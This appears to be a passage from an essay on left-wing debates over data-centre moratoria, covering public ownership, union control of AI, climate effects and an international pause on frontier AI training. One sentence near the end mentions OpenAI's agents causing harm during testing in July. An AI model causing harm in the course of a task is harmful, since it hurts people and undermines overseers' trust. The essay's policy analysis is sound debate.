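Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, criticised the campaign in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, April 2026). She called a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. She argued that it borrows the methods of NIMBY ("not in my backyard") politics, in which residents obstruct projects with red tape, and avoids the harder job of building democratic oversight. It would also, she argued, probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop.

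The most likely mechanism is scarcity. If nobody can build data centres, the companies that already own them can charge more for computing. A bank could pay the higher price more easily than a rural school, and a school in a poor country might do without. This reasoning fits productivist premises because it assumes that computing power is useful and that more people should have it. The effect would be weaker if users had alternatives. Schneier on Security notes that Chinese laboratories are making powerful models cheaper to run and that enthusiasts are shrinking open-weight models, so the owners of large data centres may have less power over prices than Buck fears.

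Taylor and Levin reply that her article sounds like an opinion piece by two executives of the surveillance company Palantir, who also argued that blocking data centres would reserve AI for the rich. That resemblance doesn't make her argument wrong. Their better reply is that residents can gain leverage by delaying construction, since most of them can't make private deals with politicians as companies can. They quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Aaron Regunberg had made the same case in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), where he described a moratorium as the only leverage available rather than the end goal.

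This leverage works only on a company that can't build elsewhere. Saline had very little, a state like New York has more, and a national government has the most. In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Buck proposes regulating AI as a public utility and creating public jobs for displaced workers. Taylor and Levin say it is unclear how she would achieve democratic control, and the companies would certainly resist it. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a utility law could be the kind of legislation that ends the moratorium.

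### Whose movement is it?

Brian Merchant also answered Buck. He found all but one or two of her points unconvincing and thought she had badly misread the class politics of data-centre fights. But he welcomed the debate, because he wants the left to ask who is fighting data centres, why, and whether these movements are a dead end or a beginning.

Regunberg calls the movement the kind of working-class coalition the left has dreamed of. His examples are residents of El Paso who packed a recreation centre, suburban homeowners in Missouri, families in Georgia and conservative farmers in Michigan. These examples give little support to the charge of elitism, which Taylor and Levin attribute to Buck, but the groups are not quite a working-class coalition in Marx's sense. A farmer who can turn down millions for his land owns means of production and has different interests from the electrician who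 would wire the data centre.

Workers are also divided. According to In These Times' *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, a union of graduate employees at the University of Michigan has joined the opposition. Construction unions have often supported data centres because their members build them. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion piece against that city's pause, cites a Brookings study of 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. Over five to six years, private employment rose by 4 to 5 per cent and real wages by 3 to 4 per cent. Most of those data centres predate the AI boom, so the results may not hold for the much larger sites that companies are building now. Still, a socialist who wants construction workers to support a pause needs to offer them other work.

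Al-Gharib, writing for the Marxist group Workers' Voice, hopes that AI will unite office workers who fear for their jobs with manual workers who lost ground decades ago. He connects the protests to the metabolic rift and to the demand for community control. But he also says that companies have responded to resistance by looking for sites in poorer, rural and Indigenous communities, which supports Buck's case. He cites activists who count at least 106 proposed projects on or near Native lands. If this is right, every town that refuses a data centre makes it more likely that a weaker community gets it. This is a serious objection to local moratoria, but a national moratorium would largely avoid it.

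### Kwet and Tanuro on what a pause leaves out

Michael Kwet, who wants to phase out the American technology giants, criticises the federal bill on ZNetwork for accepting their ownership of AI. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want federal reviewers to check that AI products respect privacy and civil rights before release, but Kwet replies that a later government could switch surveillance back on. They also want American workers to share the gains. He objects that workers would have to fight for their share repeatedly while the same billionaires kept control. The bill also does nothing about digital colonialism, his name for American companies' dominance abroad. He thinks a moratorium would at best create "speedbumps".

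Unlike most critics of data centres, Kwet considers their direct footprint small. He puts AI's emissions in 2035 below 1 per cent of the world total even on a high projection, and notes that golf courses use about as much water as many large data centres. He also writes that data centres will use 3 per cent of the world's energy by then, but the IEA's projection is about 3 per cent of electricity, or roughly 1 per cent of energy, which supports his point more strongly. Kwet argues that the real damage comes from concentrated wealth and from the oil companies, industrial farms and fashion firms that digital technology helps to expand.

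Kwet is right that a freeze on construction leaves ownership where it is, and that it could even enrich the owners of existing data centres by making the facilities scarcer. However, Fetterman opposes the moratorium bill because he thinks it would weaken America's lead, which is more or less what Kwet wants, so they can't both be right about its effects. Kwet doesn't object to people calling for moratoria, and his alternative, a worldwide plan to socialise the digital economy, would need far more power than the moratorium campaign has now.

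Tanuro also wants more than a pause. In thesis 28, published on Links, he demands a moratorium on data centres "and other heavy AI infrastructure". Any further building would have to wait for a global strategy to reduce inequality, manage water and minerals sustainably, restore damaged ecosystems, and cut greenhouse gases by binding amounts in line with the Paris Agreement. Sanders's moratorium could end with one act of Congress, but Tanuro's would in practice have no foreseeable end, because it depends on a plan that governments have failed to agree on for decades. He may not mind that, but he doesn't say who would decide that the conditions had been met.

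### Four measures compared

Tanuro also supports public ownership and union control of workplace AI. People who worry about extinction often propose an internationally agreed pause on training the most powerful models. The table compares these proposals with a data-centre moratorium. Its judgements about each camp are inferences from that camp's premises.

| Measure | Whose premises support it? | Would it cut emissions? | Would it slow dangerous AI? | Could construction move abroad? |
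|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium in one country | Mainly ecosocialists' | Yes at home, less worldwide | Somewhat, at least for a few years | Yes, fairly easily |
| Public ownership | Both camps', though ecosocialists also want limits | Only if the owner chooses cleaner power or less computing | Only if the owner chooses to wait | Existing sites would stay, but new private ones could go abroad |
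| Union control of workplace AI | Both camps' | Very little | Very little, unless it covers AI laboratories | It gives little reason to move data centres, but office jobs could go |
| International pause on frontier training | Both camps', if they count human survival | A little | Yes, if inspectors can enforce it | Only to countries outside the agreement |

Data centres are on course to emit about 120 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year by 2030, and a worldwide moratorium could at most prevent that rise. An American moratorium would prevent less, because companies would build part of the capacity elsewhere. OpenAI had already announced a large site in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The bill's restrictions on AI exports might limit this relocation if they covered chips. Emissions could still fall a good deal if the work moved to Europe, where renewables and nuclear power supply most of the electricity,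 but could rise if it moved to a country that relies on coal.

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that moratoria don't build generators or fix the grid's problems. That is true, but a utility that expects fewer data centres also has less reason to build the gas plants that worry Kunkel. In *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* she calls blocking data centres "the leading edge" of a larger fight against growth.

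A moratorium would slow dangerous AI mainly by limiting how much computing capacity developers could add, and would have much the same gaps as a cap on electricity. The law that ends the moratorium might matter more for safety than the moratorium. But the pre-release review that Sanders wants would come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Buck's utility plan is a milder form of public ownership, and it could raise emissions. American regulators usually let a private utility earn a fixed rate of return on what it invests, which gives it a reason to build more. Regulating AI companies the same way might lead them to build more data centres. An ecosocialist would therefore want the regulator to cap total computing as well as prices.

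Union control has the best record so far, though in a narrow field. Kunkel describes how the Writers Guild won a rule that AI output can't count as "literary material", which protects writers' pay and credits, and how actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves. But only about 10 per cent of American workers, and under 6 per cent of those in the private sector, belong to unions. A screenwriters' contract also has no effect on what an AI laboratory trains. A union of the laboratory's own engineers could have a large effect if its members could refuse to start a training run.

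A pause on frontier training directly targets the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None did, and each could say that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. An agreement between governments would have to solve that problem, perhaps by limiting the computing used in any one training run and letting inspectors check large data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments have some chance of tracking them.

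Such a pause would do little for the climate. A training run that drew 300 megawatts for 90 days (an illustrative figure) would use about 0.65 terawatt-hours. Twenty such runs a year would use less than 3 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. The pause would save more electricity if companies built fewer data centres because they no longer expected training runs to keep growing.

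### What both camps could accept

Union control is the easiest point for the two sides to agree on. Huber's strategy depends on workers who can stop production, and Tanuro wants workers to have a veto. The two sides might want that power used differently, since a productivist would usually prefer that a union accept a machine in exchange for shorter hours rather than keep it out.

Productivists and ecosocialists could also both accept an international pause on frontier training, if they give weight to human survival. The pause would leave existing models and ordinary data centres running, so a productivist would give up much less than under Tanuro's moratorium. It would do little for the climate, but an ecosocialist would lose nothing by accepting it. But the United States and China would have to agree to it, and neither Huber's unions nor the anti-data-centre movement can make them.

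The most promising compromise is to allow a new data centre only if it adds its own clean power, pays for its grid connection and employs union labour. These conditions are close to those Sanders wants before lifting the moratorium, and they fit Huber's programme of public investment and well-paid work. Tanuro could support them as a first step. The two sides would still disagree about a company that met every condition, because a productivist would let it build, while Tanuro would first ask whether society needed the computing.
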